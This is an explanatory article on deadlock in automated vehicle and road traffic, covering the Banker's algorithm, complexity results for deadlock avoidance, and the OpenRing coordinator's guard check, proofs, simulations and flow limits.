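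A second theorem allows rings if vehicles can change their routes. It requires that a vehicle never drive in circles and that it eventually take any useful position that keeps becoming free. Also, no group of vehicles may ever have all its useful next positions occupied by its own members. Au and colleagues suggest laws that would make automated vehicles choose another route when they have been stuck for too long. This would help the 40 cars if one of the four at the front could go straight on into a street with room, but not if those streets were full of cars waiting to turn into the block.

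Perronnet, Abbas-Turki and El Moudni (2014), in *Vehicle routing through deadlock-free policy for cooperative traffic control*, addressed the same problem for automated vehicles that negotiate the right of way at each junction, and extended the method from one junction to a network. Perronnet, Buisson and colleagues (2019) returned to it in *Deadlock Prevention of Self-Driving Vehicles in a Network of Intersections*. The 2025 schemes of Soltani and colleagues and of Huang, by contrast, order vehicles at a single junction. To prevent a ring across several junctions, a coordinator has to know, before it lets a vehicle through, whether the vehicles beyond the exit will still be able to move.

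## How hard is it to tell whether a traffic state will end in deadlock?

In the earlier example of two cars entering a long single-lane road from opposite ends, the wait-for graph has no arrows until the cars meet, because both are still moving. But if neither car can reverse or turn off, no sequence of moves gets both out. *Avoiding Deadlocks via Weak Deadlock Sets* (Oriolo and Russo Russo, 2024) calls such a state "bound to deadlock", and calls a state safe if at least one sequence of moves brings every vehicle to its destination. A single bad move can turn a safe state into one that is bound to deadlock, so to avoid deadlock, a coordinator has to check each move before allowing it.

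Finding vehicles that are already deadlocked is easy. Reveliotis's *On the state liveness of some classes of guidepath-based transport systems* gives a test for vehicles on fixed lanes. The test repeatedly finds a vehicle that can move forward, deletes it from the map and frees its space. Any vehicles left at the end are deadlocked. On the single-lane road, the test deletes both cars and finds nothing wrong, because it permanently removes any car that can move one step.

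Coffman and colleagues distinguished three strategies against deadlock, all of which can be used on the single-lane road. Prevention changes the rules so that a deadlock cannot arise, for example by making the road one-way. Under avoidance, a car may enter unless another is coming towards it, so several cars can follow one another through. Detection lets the cars meet and then makes one back up. Lawley and Reveliotis, in *Deadlock Avoidance for Sequential Resource Allocation Systems*, note that prevention tends to waste capacity, whereas detection restricts traffic least but stops it whenever a deadlock occurs. Avoidance lies in between. The least restrictive avoidance policy is the maximally permissive one, which refuses only moves that lead to a doomed state.

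### The Banker's algorithm

The best-known avoidance method comes from computing. Dijkstra (1965), in *Cooperating sequential processes*, described a banker with a fixed amount of money. Each customer states in advance the most they will ever need, borrows one coin at a time, and repays everything after finishing their business. Before paying out a coin, the banker checks the state that would result:

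1. Find a customer whose remaining claim does not exceed the cash in hand.
2. Assume that this customer borrows the rest, finishes and repays the whole loan.
3. Repeat with the larger amount of cash. If every customer can finish in this way, pay out the coin. Otherwise, make the customer wait.

Dijkstra's example is a computer with 100 pages of memory. One program may need up to 80 pages and holds 40, another may need up to 60 and holds 20, and 40 pages are free. Each program asks for one more page. If both get it, 38 pages are free and each program may still need 39, so neither is certain to finish. If only the larger program gets a page, it may need 39 more and 39 are free, so it can finish and return its 80 pages, more than enough for the other. The banker therefore grants one request and delays the other.

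In traffic, the pieces of road are the resources and the vehicles are the programs. A vehicle holds one piece of road until it gets the next one on its route. Lawley and Reveliotis study this pattern for parts that move between machines in a factory. Traffic differs from banking, where coins are interchangeable, because a vehicle needs particular pieces of road and never needs its whole route at once.

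Reveliotis describes a version of this check for AGVs that return to a depot. It accepts a state if the vehicles can drive to the depot one at a time, in some order, while those still waiting stay where they are. The check is fast because a vehicle that has reached the depot only frees space, so no earlier choice needs revising.

The method never lets the floor enter a doomed state, but it also rejects some safe ones. In an example from Oriolo and Russo Russo, three bays, A, B and C, are each full with two vehicles. A stretch of road with room for one vehicle joins each pair of bays. The vehicles in A are going to B, those in B to C, and those in C to A. A vehicle needs a free place to enter its destination bay, and it leaves the floor once it is in. No vehicle can finish while the other five stay where they are, so the banker's check fails. But the state is safe, because one vehicle can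 pull out of A onto the road to B, which frees a place in A. The two vehicles from C can then enter A one after the other and leave the floor. After that, the two from B can go to C, and then the two from A can go to B.

### Why the general question is hard

An exact test would have to find such a sequence whenever one exists. Trying every sequence takes too long, because the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. Lawley and Reveliotis proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, even though each vehicle holds only one place at a time. One can check a proposed sequence quickly, but a fast way to decide whether one exists would also give a fast way to solve every other problem whose solutions one can check quickly. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power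 of the problem's size.

Their proof translates a logic puzzle into traffic. The puzzle is to decide whether the variables in a set of clauses, such as "x or not y or z", can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. For each variable, one vehicle stands on a place labelled "x" and another on a place labelled "not x", with a single waiting place ahead for both. Whichever vehicle moves up frees its place, which amounts to choosing a value for the variable. For each clause, a group of seven vehicles can clear one piece of a long single-lane road only if one of the three places named in the clause is free.

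Two more vehicles have to drive along this road in opposite directions. If the choice satisfies every clause, the whole road is clear, and one vehicle can drive through before the other enters. If some clause fails, its piece of road stays blocked. The two vehicles can then make room for the others only by entering from both ends, which puts them in the same position as the two cars at the start of this section. A puzzle with 20 variables and 80 clauses becomes a floor with 602 vehicles, so the translation itself is quick.

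Reveliotis and Roszkowska noted in *On the Complexity of Maximally Permissive Deadlock Avoidance in Multi-Vehicle Traffic Systems* (2010) that researchers on vehicle traffic had long assumed it was hard to tell whether a traffic state will end in deadlock. They proved the question NP-complete for systems in which each process uses one resource at a time in a fixed order. Reveliotis and Tomáš Masopust later extended the result to automated guided vehicles with fixed routes through zones that hold one vehicle each. The result applies whether or not the vehicles can reverse, so fixed routes alone are enough to make the problem hard. Abrahamsen, Geft and colleagues also treat coordinating robots along given paths as NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

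These results concern the worst case, and many real floors are much easier. Because a program can quickly detect an existing deadlock, Lawley and Reveliotis trace the difficulty to states that are not yet deadlocked but will inevitably become so. If a network has no such states, a coordinator only has to check whether the next move would create a deadlock.

### Two places in every section

The figure of eight from the discussion of path capacity shows how such states arise. Whichever car entered the empty junction first deadlocked the other loop. If the junction had room for two cars side by side, both could enter, and each could then take the place the other had left.

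Lawley and Reveliotis report a general form of this observation by Maria Pia Fanti and colleagues. A state can be one move away from an unavoidable deadlock only if the network has closed routes that all meet at a single place with room for only one vehicle. *Optimal Petri-net-based polynomial-complexity deadlock-avoidance policies for automated manufacturing systems* (2009) models factories as Petri nets and likewise singles out one-unit resources that several circuits share.

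If every section of a network can hold at least two vehicles, any state that must end in deadlock already contains one. Checking whether the next move would create a deadlock is then enough to avoid one, and this check forbids no safe move. Doshi, Tripathi and colleagues give a short proof for railways whose sections have at least two parallel tracks in *Linear-Time Optimal Deadlock Detection for Efficient Scheduling in Multi-Track Railway Networks*. They draw one node for each section, coloured red if a track is free and black if all are full. Each train adds an arrow from its section to the next one on its journey. The state is safe if and only if every black node has a path of arrows to a red one.

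If some black node has no such path, all the sections one can reach from it are full, and their trains want only one another's tracks. They are already deadlocked. Otherwise, there is always a move that preserves the condition:

- If a train's next section is empty, the train moves there. The section has at least two tracks, so one stays free.
- If every section in the diagram holds a train, one can pick one arrow from each section so that the arrows lead round a circle that includes a free track. The train behind that track moves into it. This may fill the section, but it frees a track in the section the train has left, and the other sections can still reach that one by following the circle.

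Each move shortens the trains' combined remaining journey by one section, so all of them eventually arrive. With single tracks the first step fails because the train fills the empty section, as the first car into the junction did in the figure of eight.

The test needs only each train's next section, and its computation grows in proportion to the number of trains. Doshi and colleagues tried it on timetables from three parts of the Indian railway network and on eight invented networks. They compared it with a cautious rule, which lets a train stop only where another track remains free, and a greedy rule, which requires only that the train have at least two possible moves. The greedy rule led to deadlock on three of the invented networks, while the test and the cautious rule never did.

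On the Konkan coast line, the average delay was 60 minutes with the cautious rule and 43 with the exact one. The greedy rule did about as well as the exact rule there, so on quiet lines an exact test may add little besides the guarantee. Most of the Konkan line has only one track between stations, so the two-track proof does not apply directly. Doshi and colleagues handled this by moving each train that left a station to the next one before moving any other train, so that no train stopped between stations.

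Oriolo and Russo Russo turned the same idea into a theorem for networks that mix large and small sections. They call a state "wise" if no vehicle is in a section that holds only one. A wise state is safe if it contains no "weak deadlock set", a broader version of a deadlocked group that can include some one-vehicle sections. A program can check both conditions in polynomial time. The theorem doesn't cover states with a vehicle in a one-vehicle section, though some of those are safe too.

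One-vehicle places are also harmless if vehicles always enter them from the same place or always leave them for the same place. This covers a one-way lane even if each of its zones holds a single vehicle, but not a two-way single-lane road, where vehicles enter every zone from both sides. OpenRing adapts the two-place result to lanes in which only the front vehicle can leave.

### AGV floors with one vehicle per zone

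Many AGV systems divide their lanes into zones and allow only one vehicle in each. This keeps vehicles apart, but it means the two-place guarantee doesn't apply. Reveliotis showed that the difficulty then depends on whether the vehicles have a depot to retire to, whether they choose their routes as they travel, and whether they can reverse inside a zone. The table combines his results with those in *Polynomial-Time Optimal Liveness Enforcement for Guidepath-based Transport Systems* (Reveliotis, Masopust and Ibrahim, 2021).

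| Depot | Routes | Reversing | How hard it is to tell whether a state is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Chosen on the way | Yes | No test needed, since every state is safe |
| Yes | Chosen on the way | No | Polynomial time |
| Yes | Fixed | Either | NP-complete |
| No | Chosen on the way | Yes | No test needed if enough zones are free |
| No | Chosen on the way | No | Polynomial time for some networks |

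If vehicles have a depot and can choose their routes freely, the coordinator does not need to know their future tasks. Reveliotis proved that all vehicles can complete any errands, including ones that arrive later, if and only if they can all get back to the depot from where they are now. (If vehicles cannot reverse, the network must also have no dead ends.) Once back, they can run any set of errands one at a time. Lin and colleagues cite another way to handle goals that arrive during operation, which treats shared stretches of floor as critical sections that robots take turns using.

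Reveliotis and colleagues' algorithm decides whether all vehicles can return. It represents each occupied zone as an arrow in its vehicle's direction of travel and each free zone as a plain line, since a vehicle may enter a free zone from either end. Vehicles on a ring whose arrows all point the same way round can keep circulating if the ring has a free zone. Rings form a group if they share a stretch or are connected by a stretch of free zones. A group's capacity is the number of free zones on its rings, except that the group containing the depot has unlimited capacity.

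Lanes carry vehicles from one group to another. If the group ahead has at least as many free zones as the lane has vehicles, all of them can drive in, and the empty lane then joins the two groups into one. The merged group's capacity is the sum of the two groups' capacities minus the number of vehicles that drove in. The state is safe if and only if some sequence of these mergers connects the whole floor to the depot.

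Suppose group Q has two free zones and three vehicles are heading into it on a lane from the depot's group, which is too many to fit. One more vehicle is heading into Q from group P, which has four free zones. If this vehicle goes first, P and Q merge into a group with 4 + 2 − 1 = 5 free zones, and the other three vehicles can follow. Everything is then connected to the depot, so the state is safe. If P had only one free zone, the merged group would have 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, too few for the three vehicles, and the state would be doomed. The two cars on the single-lane road are a simpler case, since they are heading into a stretch that contains no ring and therefore has no capacity.

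The algorithm avoids trying every order of mergers by first making those that leave the merged group with at least as much capacity as either part had, since these cannot prevent a later merger. It tests the remaining mergers on a copy of the map before making them.

Reveliotis and colleagues timed the method on random grids. A state with 1,200 zones and 600 vehicles took 0.03 seconds, and the slowest run they list, with 17,820 zones and 4,455 vehicles, took 37.7 seconds. A coordinator would need an answer for each move it considers, so the method looks practical for a single hall but less so for the largest grids. Random placement also made safe states hard to find once many zones were occupied or missing. On a working floor, the coordinator can avoid this problem by starting with every vehicle in the depot and allowing only safe moves.

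### Limits on numbers and the free buffer

A floor without a depot can avoid deadlock by limiting the number of vehicles. If the vehicles can reverse and choose their routes, and every zone lies on some loop, one free zone is enough for any vehicle to reach any place, because vehicles can shift the gap to wherever it is needed, as in a sliding-tile puzzle. A floor of 40 zones can then hold 39 vehicles. If a bridge of three zones joins two loops, the limit falls to 36, because vehicles need enough free space to clear the bridge. Such floors can hold many more vehicles than the protocol of Cai and colleagues allows.

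If vehicles cannot reverse, limiting their number is no longer enough. On the floor with the bridge, the limit would be 35 vehicles, but some states below it are bound to end in deadlock. Roszkowska and Reveliotis study this case in *On the liveness of guidepath-based, zone-controlled dynamically routed, closed traffic systems*. According to Reveliotis, they proved that a state within the limit is safe if and only if the vehicles can reach a state in which all zones belong to a single group of rings. They propose allowing only states of that kind and states one vehicle's transfer away from them. This rule is easy to check but forbids some safe moves.

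In a computer with many processors, a packet of data waits in a buffer until the next buffer on its route has room, so a ring of full buffers can deadlock just as a ring of full lanes does. To avoid this, network designers limit how full each ring can get. Under a rule called bubble flow control, which Lin and colleagues cite as a forerunner of their method, a packet may join a ring only if a free buffer remains afterwards. The give-way rule has the same effect on a roundabout with clear exits.

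Designers can also choose packet routes so that the dependencies between buffers never form a closed chain. The equivalent on roads would be to ban enough turns that no closed route remained.

### Which assumptions hold on roads

Most lanes between junctions hold at least two cars, as the two-place result requires. Junctions often have room for only one, but if vehicles enter only when the exit is clear, they pass through without stopping, like the trains on the Konkan line. The assumption that vehicles never reverse is also realistic, since a car in a queue can rarely back up. Reveliotis notes that even for AGVs, loads and limited sensing can make reversing cumbersome or unsafe.

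The test by Doshi and colleagues requires only each vehicle's next section rather than its full route, and a driver's indicator often shows that section. But the test relies on vehicles keeping to that choice, and a driver who turns into a different street at the last moment may close a ring that the coordinator had kept open.

The hardest condition to meet is that vehicles obey the coordinator. It sometimes has to refuse a move into a street that still has a free place, because the move would complete a ring of blocked traffic some distance away. A human driver with a green light and a clear exit sees no reason to wait, and the laws on keeping junctions clear do not require it. Even a few drivers who go ahead could undo the guarantee against deadlock for the automated cars around them.

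The models also assume that vehicles disappear on arrival, whereas on roads a queue for a full car park can extend back into the network, as in the school example. Vehicles of different lengths cause another difficulty. Oriolo and Russo Russo cite a proof that the problem is NP-complete for trains long enough to occupy several places at once, even if they can choose their routes. A few articulated lorries could therefore put a road network outside the easy cases.

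## Can a local check keep every closed route moving, and what does it cost?

A coordinator can keep every closed route moving on a floor of one-way lanes by making one short check before each move, as long as every lane between two crossings has room for at least two vehicles. Lin and colleagues proved this for OpenRing in November 2026. The guarantee also rules out vehicles stopping inside a crossing, which limits how many vehicles a lane can carry.

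### The check

OpenRing divides the floor into one-way segments, each of which runs from one crossing to the next and holds up to *B* vehicles in a queue. Every vehicle follows a route that ends at an exit, and exits always have room. A separate program, the planner, proposes routes and the order in which vehicles should pass each crossing. The coordinator can follow these proposals, but it lets a vehicle move to its next segment only after a check that Lin and colleagues call the guard:

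1. If the next segment has no free place, the vehicle waits.
2. If the segment would still have a free place after the move, the vehicle may go.
3. If the vehicle would take the last free place, the coordinator looks up which segment the front vehicle there needs next. If that segment is full too, it looks up where the front vehicle of that one is going, and so on.
4. If this trail reaches a segment with a free place, the vehicle may go. If the trail comes back to the segment where it began, the vehicle has to wait.

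The trail passes through each segment at most once, and the work depends on how many full segments are in a chain, not on the size of the floor. The coordinator only has to track how many vehicles are in each segment and where the front one is going next.

The coordinator counts a vehicle on its next segment from the moment it approves the move, even if the vehicle is still on the old one. Otherwise, a vehicle on its way through a crossing would be counted on neither segment, and the coordinator could assign the same place twice. It never withdraws an approval. An approved vehicle still waits at its stop line until it physically has room ahead, so it does not have to stop in the crossing.

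### Seven vehicles on a ring of four segments

Suppose four segments, numbered 1 to 4 in the direction of travel, form a ring around a block, and each has room for two vehicles. Segments 1, 2 and 3 are full, and segment 4 holds one vehicle. All seven vehicles are continuing around the block. Another vehicle, X, is waiting on an aisle outside the ring, at the crossing between segments 3 and 4. It also needs to enter segment 4.

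X arrived first, so the coordinator checks it first. X would take the last place on segment 4. The front vehicle on segment 4 needs segment 1, the one on 1 needs 2, the one on 2 needs 3, and the one on 3 needs 4. Segments 1, 2 and 3 are already full, so admitting X would leave none of these vehicles able to move, and X has to wait.

The coordinator then checks the front vehicle on segment 3, which needs the same place. The trail again runs from 4 to 1, 2 and 3. But this vehicle would have left segment 3, which would therefore have a free place, so it may go. The front vehicle on segment 2 can then take the place on segment 3, and so on round the ring:

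| Move | Vehicles on 1 | On 2 | On 3 | On 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| From 3 to 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| From 2 to 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| From 1 to 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| From 4 to 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

After four moves, one vehicle from each segment has moved up, and the free place has travelled once round the ring against the traffic. If X had entered, it would have filled the last of the eight places, and none of the eight vehicles could have moved again.

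Whether X may enter depends on where the vehicles are going. If the front vehicle on segment 2 is about to leave the ring for an aisle with a free place, the trail from X ends at that aisle, and X may enter. All four segments are then full, but that front vehicle can still leave. A cap of seven vehicles on the ring would have held X back unnecessarily. If the aisle were also full, the trail would continue along it, so the check covers longer closed routes that share a segment with the ring.

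The check also handles the figure of eight, where a limit on the number of cars in each loop did not work. OpenRing would treat the two streets as segments with room for ten cars each, and the junction as a crossing where no car may stop. Suppose the east street is full, the west street has one free place, and the front car on each street needs to enter the other. The coordinator would give the free place to the east street's front car rather than to any car from outside. The west street's front car could then cross into the place this frees on the east street.

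### Two places, checked routes and orders that lapse

Whenever the coordinator refuses a place to one vehicle, it can give that place to another vehicle at the same crossing. In the example, it refused X and let the front vehicle of segment 3 go. This works in general because a trail that closes must return to its starting segment through a vehicle waiting to enter that segment. If that vehicle goes instead, it leaves a free place behind, which ends the trail.

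The argument works only if *B* is at least 2. A segment with one free place then already holds a vehicle, and the trail starts from that vehicle whichever newcomer enters. If *B* is 1, the newcomer becomes the front vehicle, so each candidate has its own trail, and all of these trails may close. Suppose X is on segment *a* and Y is on segment *e*. Both need to enter the empty segment *b*, after which X must go to *e* and Y to *a*. If X enters *b*, it needs Y's place while Y needs *b*, and the reverse happens if Y enters. The coordinator would refuse both of them forever, and the floor can never empty even though no ring is full.

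Lin and colleagues describe the same trap on an ordinary one-way four-by-four grid, where two chains of full segments, seven and three segments long, meet at a single empty segment. Floors with one vehicle per segment therefore need a guard that keeps a whole segment empty instead of one place.

A route change can close a ring without any vehicle moving. When eight vehicles fill the ring and the front vehicle on segment 2 is about to leave the ring, a planner might send that vehicle on to segment 3 instead. Every front vehicle would then need the next segment, which is full. The coordinator therefore also follows the trail for a proposed new route, and keeps the old route if the trail closes. It needs to do this only for the front vehicle of a full segment. A vehicle further back can reach the front only after another has left the segment and freed a place, and the next vehicle to fill that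 place triggers the usual check.

OpenRing also limits how many times each vehicle may change its route (ten in the tests). Without this limit, a planner could keep sending a vehicle round the same block, and it would never arrive.

Planned orders can contradict one another, as in the earlier example of vehicles A and B, and stop traffic even when no segment is full. The check cannot detect this, so planned orders need a time limit. In OpenRing, a crossing follows the planned order for only a set time after its last approval, ten seconds in most of the tests. After that, any vehicle that passes the check may go, in order of arrival. If the planner fails altogether, the crossings switch to order of arrival at once and the vehicles keep their current routes.

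### What the proofs establish

Lin and colleagues prove that no sequence of moves, entries, exits and route changes can create a full ring, whatever the planner proposes. A full ring depends only on which segments are full and where their front vehicles are going, so a new one can appear only when a segment fills up or the front vehicle of a full segment gets a new route. The coordinator checks both. Vehicles enter the floor on entry segments, which no ring passes through, and departing vehicles only free up places. The proof holds even if the coordinator learns the vehicles' positions late, because the coordinator relies on its own record of approvals.

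A second theorem shows that once disturbances have ended, and as long as vehicles remain on the floor, the coordinator approves a move or a vehicle exits within *T_f* + *D₀*. Vehicles that already have approval clear their crossings within *D₀*, and the planned orders lapse within their time limit *T_f*. Some front vehicle must then have a free place ahead, because otherwise the vehicles would be waiting in a full ring. If the coordinator refuses that vehicle, another one at the same crossing can go. In undisturbed tests the slowest vehicle cleared its crossing 13 seconds after approval, so with a ten-second limit on orders the bound would be about 23 seconds.

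If no more vehicles enter, those on the floor will also all leave eventually. To prove this, Lin and colleagues add up the segments each vehicle still has ahead of it, plus *L* for every route change it has left, where *L* is the greatest length of a route. Each move lowers this total by one. A route change adds at most *L* − 1 segments and removes *L* for the change used, so it also lowers the total. Since the total cannot fall below zero, 40 vehicles with routes of up to ten segments and ten changes each will all leave within 4,400 moves and route changes.

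The theorem on least intervention shows that OpenRing does not avoid full rings by refusing far more moves than necessary. If every segment has at least two places, a floor can always empty on its present routes unless it has a full ring, where no vehicle can be the first to leave its segment. Every move that the coordinator refuses for lack of a way out would therefore have made the floor impossible to empty on those routes.

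The earlier look-ahead theory had already shown this for fixed routes. Lin and colleagues extend it to floors with a planner that may fail at any moment. If a coordinator lets a ring fill because the planner could still reroute one of the vehicles, and the planner then fails, the ring is stuck. So any method that changes routes only when a planner proposes it, and that must keep vehicles moving if the planner fails, has to refuse the same moves as OpenRing. This does not apply to coordinators that can reroute vehicles themselves, because they could let a ring fill and then send one vehicle another way, like a driver who gives up on a left turn.

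The planner still determines how fast traffic moves. OpenRing keeps a good plan's order at every crossing if the check never blocks the plan and no planned vehicle arrives so late that the order lapses. With a bad plan, the floor keeps moving, but the guaranteed minimum is tiny. With routes of ten segments, ten route changes and the 23-second bound, it is one vehicle every 42 minutes, while the simulated floors delivered dozens a minute. Lin and colleagues also prove that finding the fastest order is NP-hard, even with three crossings and a check that never refuses anything.

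### Tests on eight simulated floors

Lin and colleagues simulated AGVs with their full outlines on eight floors where each segment holds two vehicles. Three floors are regular grids with 3×3, 4×4 and 6×6 crossings, a fourth is a grid with blocks of uneven length, and a fifth is a warehouse with workstations along one wall. The other three have curved lanes: the hall with a roundabout, the lattice of touching roundabouts, and a fab loop, which is a stadium-shaped main loop with eight side bays like the overhead transport in chip factories. Each run covered at least 20 minutes.

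The main experiment compared three planners running alone and inside OpenRing, with the same arrivals. Priority-based search (PBS) plans vehicles one at a time in order of priority, PIBT lets a blocked vehicle pass its priority to the vehicle in its way, and LaCAM searches quickly for a joint plan. Each planner ran alone 42 times, with three runs on every floor without disturbance and three more on six of the floors under heavy disturbance. PBS deadlocked in 18 runs, PIBT in 37 and LaCAM in 25, for a total of 80 out of 126. None of the 126 runs inside OpenRing deadlocked.

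In the runs without OpenRing, the crossings kept to the planned order with no time limit, so the result reflects this way of carrying out a plan as much as the planners themselves. Lin and colleagues also ran an idealised model in which vehicles have no bodies, move exactly as planned and may wait inside crossings. In that model, neither PIBT nor LaCAM deadlocked in 132 runs when they could choose routes freely. On routes with several turns, PIBT delivered 99.8% of the arrivals, against 98.9% for OpenRing. The planners had trouble once vehicles took up space and ran late.

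On the two smaller grids, Lin and colleagues compared more methods. Their version of RHCR uses the same PBS planner as OpenRing but without the check or the time limit. SADG carries out a plan but may switch the order of two vehicles when one is late. The last column of the table counts runs in a physics simulator on several floors, excluding the fab loop.

| Method | Vehicles per minute, undisturbed | Vehicles per minute, heavy disturbance | Deadlocked runs | Deadlocked runs, physics simulator |
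|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRing | 49 | 41 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 21 |
| OpenRing without a planner | 43 | 33 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 20 |
| RHCR | 46 | 34 | 6 of 48 | 0 of 18 |
| SADG | 26 | 24 | 13 of 36 | 1 of 18 |
| Order of arrival, no check | 1 | 0 | 36 of 36 | 13 of 21 |

In a run on the 4×4 grid under heavy disturbance, late vehicles led to a deadlock of space. RHCR at first delivered as many vehicles as OpenRing. Then stops delayed some of them, a vehicle took the last free place on a ring, and all 36 vehicles stood still from 448 seconds on. On the 6×6 grid, SADG failed through a deadlock of order. Crossings were still held for vehicles that were late or had stopped in an aisle, while the vehicles behind them had free segments ahead. By 248 seconds, all 72 vehicles had stopped. ADG, a simpler method that never switches the planned order, did not deadlock on the grids, but it delivered only 16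 to 18 vehicles a minute on the two smaller ones because it waited for every late vehicle.

On the fab loop, every run of RHCR and of plain order of arrival deadlocked, with or without disturbance. On the roundabout lattice, order of arrival never deadlocked and the check refused no moves. RHCR still deadlocked in four of six runs there, which suggests that the planner caused the deadlocks on this floor. OpenRing had no deadlocks in its 18 runs on the three curved floors and delivered the most on each.

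#### Removing one part at a time

An ablation on the two smaller grids shows what each part contributes. Every variant ran 12 times undisturbed and 12 times under heavy disturbance.

Every run deadlocked when the planner, the check and the time limit were all removed. No run deadlocked with the check alone, but the floors delivered 4 fewer vehicles a minute than with full OpenRing in undisturbed runs and 7 fewer in disturbed runs. Removing only the check changed nothing in undisturbed runs, but 2 of the 12 disturbed runs deadlocked. When the time limit was removed as well, 3 disturbed runs and one undisturbed run deadlocked.

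The check and order of arrival together reached about 90% of the full rate without disturbance and just over 80% with it, although Lin and colleagues credit the planner with most of the throughput. The planner mattered more on the 6×6 grid, where PBS and PIBT added about 30%. LaCAM added nothing there because its searches used up most of the time allowed.

The time limit on orders made little difference by itself, because PBS makes a new plan every two seconds and a bad order seldom lasts. It matters more with worse planners. The simplest planner that Lin and colleagues tried ranks vehicles by when they entered the floor. It deadlocked in 23 of 24 runs with a binding order and no check, and in none inside OpenRing. In a separate series of 84 runs, throughput was highest with a 5-second limit when there was no disturbance and a 10-second limit when there was. Shorter limits discarded orders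 that were still good, and longer ones kept vehicles waiting behind late vehicles.

The coordinator rarely had to overrule the planner. In the ablation runs, 94% of approvals followed the plan when there was no disturbance and 89% when there was, and refusals by the check accounted for less than 2%. The coordinator refused one of about 76,000 proposed route changes. The route check is almost never needed with a reasonable planner, but the proof would not cover every planner without it.

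#### Physics and a lost planner

Lin and colleagues repeated some tests in Isaac Sim, a robot simulator that models the vehicles' dynamics. On the floor with uneven blocks, when vehicles were served in order of arrival, the first permanent stop came at 243 seconds, and eventually all 39 vehicles stood still. With OpenRing and the same arrivals, at most two vehicles at any time had been standing for 20 seconds. On the fab loop, every planner deadlocked within 250 seconds when run alone, and none did inside OpenRing. In the 98 runs in the table, vehicles always stayed at least 16 cm apart. RHCR did not deadlock in any of its 18 runs in the table, so outside the fab loop OpenRing's measured benefit over RHCR was a small gain in deliveries.

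Lin and colleagues switched off the planner after 200 seconds of a 600-second physics run on the smallest grid. Traffic kept moving, with 29 vehicles delivered a minute, compared with 31 when the planner stayed on and 28 when there was no planner at any point. This was a single run, but the theorem covers losing the planner in general.

The largest test, again a single run, had up to 1,108 vehicles at once on a grid of 31×31 crossings and produced no deadlock. The coordinator needed about 8 milliseconds per step, so computing time would not limit a floor of that size. Lin and colleagues did not test floors of ten thousand vehicles, though researchers test some planners at that scale.

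### The limit on flow

OpenRing guarantees that no vehicle ever stops inside a crossing, even if any vehicle on a segment may stop at any moment for any length of time. Lin and colleagues prove that every method with this guarantee is subject to the same limit:

*λ* ≤ *B* / *T*

Here *λ* is the number of vehicles that pass through a segment per unit of time, and *T* is the shortest time a vehicle needs to drive from the stop line before the segment to the stop line at its end.

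To see why, suppose that more than *B* vehicles have passed the first stop line and not yet reached the second. If they all stop, the segment has room for only *B* of them, so at least one has to stop in the crossing behind it. A method that never lets a vehicle stop in the crossing can therefore never have more than *B* vehicles between the two lines. Each vehicle spends at least *T* there, so the segment can carry at most *B*/*T* vehicles per unit of time on average. If the lines are 10 m apart and AGVs drive at 1 m/s, a segment with room for two can carry at most 12 vehicles a minute. This limit applies even to a coordinator with information about the whole floor.

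A method can exceed the limit only if it lets vehicles wait in crossings, relies on them to keep to their predicted times, or takes back a move after the vehicle has passed the stop line. In the tests, PIBT did the first and RHCR the second. Sending vehicles along less busy routes can also carry more traffic without weakening the guarantee, because the limit applies to each segment separately.

The guarantee reduces flow most on short segments. In the idealised model, a segment consists of *B* cells and a crossing, a vehicle advances one cell per time step, and *T* is *B* + 1 steps. A lane where vehicles trust one another's timing can carry one vehicle per step. With the guarantee, it carries *B* / (*B* + 1 + *ω*) vehicles per step, where *ω* is the number of steps before a free place becomes known at the crossing behind. A two-vehicle segment carries two thirds of a vehicle per step with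 no delay and half a vehicle with a one-step delay. A ten-vehicle segment with a one-step delay carries 0.83 vehicles per step.

### Why the fullest ring is not the busiest

On a closed ring, flow depends on the free places as well as on the vehicles. Lin and colleagues give a formula for *Q* vehicles that circulate on a ring of *M* segments:

*λ* = min { *Q* / (*M*(*B* + 1)), (*MB* − *Q*) / (*Mω*) }

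The first term is the limit set by the vehicles. Each needs at least *B* + 1 steps per segment, so one lap takes at least *M*(*B* + 1) steps. The other term is the limit set by the *MB* − *Q* free places. Each time a vehicle moves into the next segment, a free place moves back one segment. A free place takes *ω* steps per segment, so it takes *Mω* steps to complete a lap against the traffic.

For the ring in the example, *M* is 4 and *B* is 2. With a delay of one step, the formula becomes the smaller of *Q*/12 and (8 − *Q*)/4:

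| Vehicles on the ring | Limit set by vehicles | Limit set by free places | Flow per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

With six vehicles, one passes each crossing every second step. A seventh halves the flow, because only one free place is left to circulate, and an eighth stops the ring permanently. The check keeps out the eighth vehicle but not the seventh, so the ring never stops but may move at half its best rate. To maximize flow as well, a coordinator would have to stop admitting vehicles earlier. Lin and colleagues suggest planners that account for free places as future work.

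The path capacity of Bozga and Sifakis has the same limitation, because it is one less than the number of vehicles that can block a route. The difference between the best number of vehicles and the blocking number depends on the delay. With no delay, a single free place can serve all the segments one after another in an instant, and seven vehicles produce more flow than six. In Lin and colleagues' simulations of the idealised model, the flow on a ring matched the formula at every point they tested.

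### The same curve on roads

Road networks show a similar rise and fall. *The Traffic Phases of Road Networks* (Farhi, Goursat and Quadrat, 2013) models cars on two circular one-way roads that meet at one junction, where half of the cars turn onto the other road. In one example, the road with priority has 20 cells, the other road has 40, and each cell holds one car.

With 12 cars in the model, all drive freely. With 30, the junction carries its maximum flow, and further cars only lengthen the queue on the road without priority. With 37, that queue reaches back to the junction exit and, by the model's formula, the flow falls to a little over half the maximum. From 40 cars on, the road without priority is completely full, so a car in the junction cannot enter it and all traffic stops. The model has no rule to keep the last car out.

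The two roads together have 59 cells, so the system freezes when it is about two thirds full. The priority rule causes this because cars on the other road have to queue while cars on the priority road drive through and turn into the other road. In a simulated city of 4×4 junctions, Farhi and colleagues found that traffic froze with 188 cars on 304 places, after one loop of streets without priority had filled up. With traffic lights, it froze only at higher densities. The best and the blocking numbers of cars on real streets therefore depend on how the junctions work as well as on how long the streets are.

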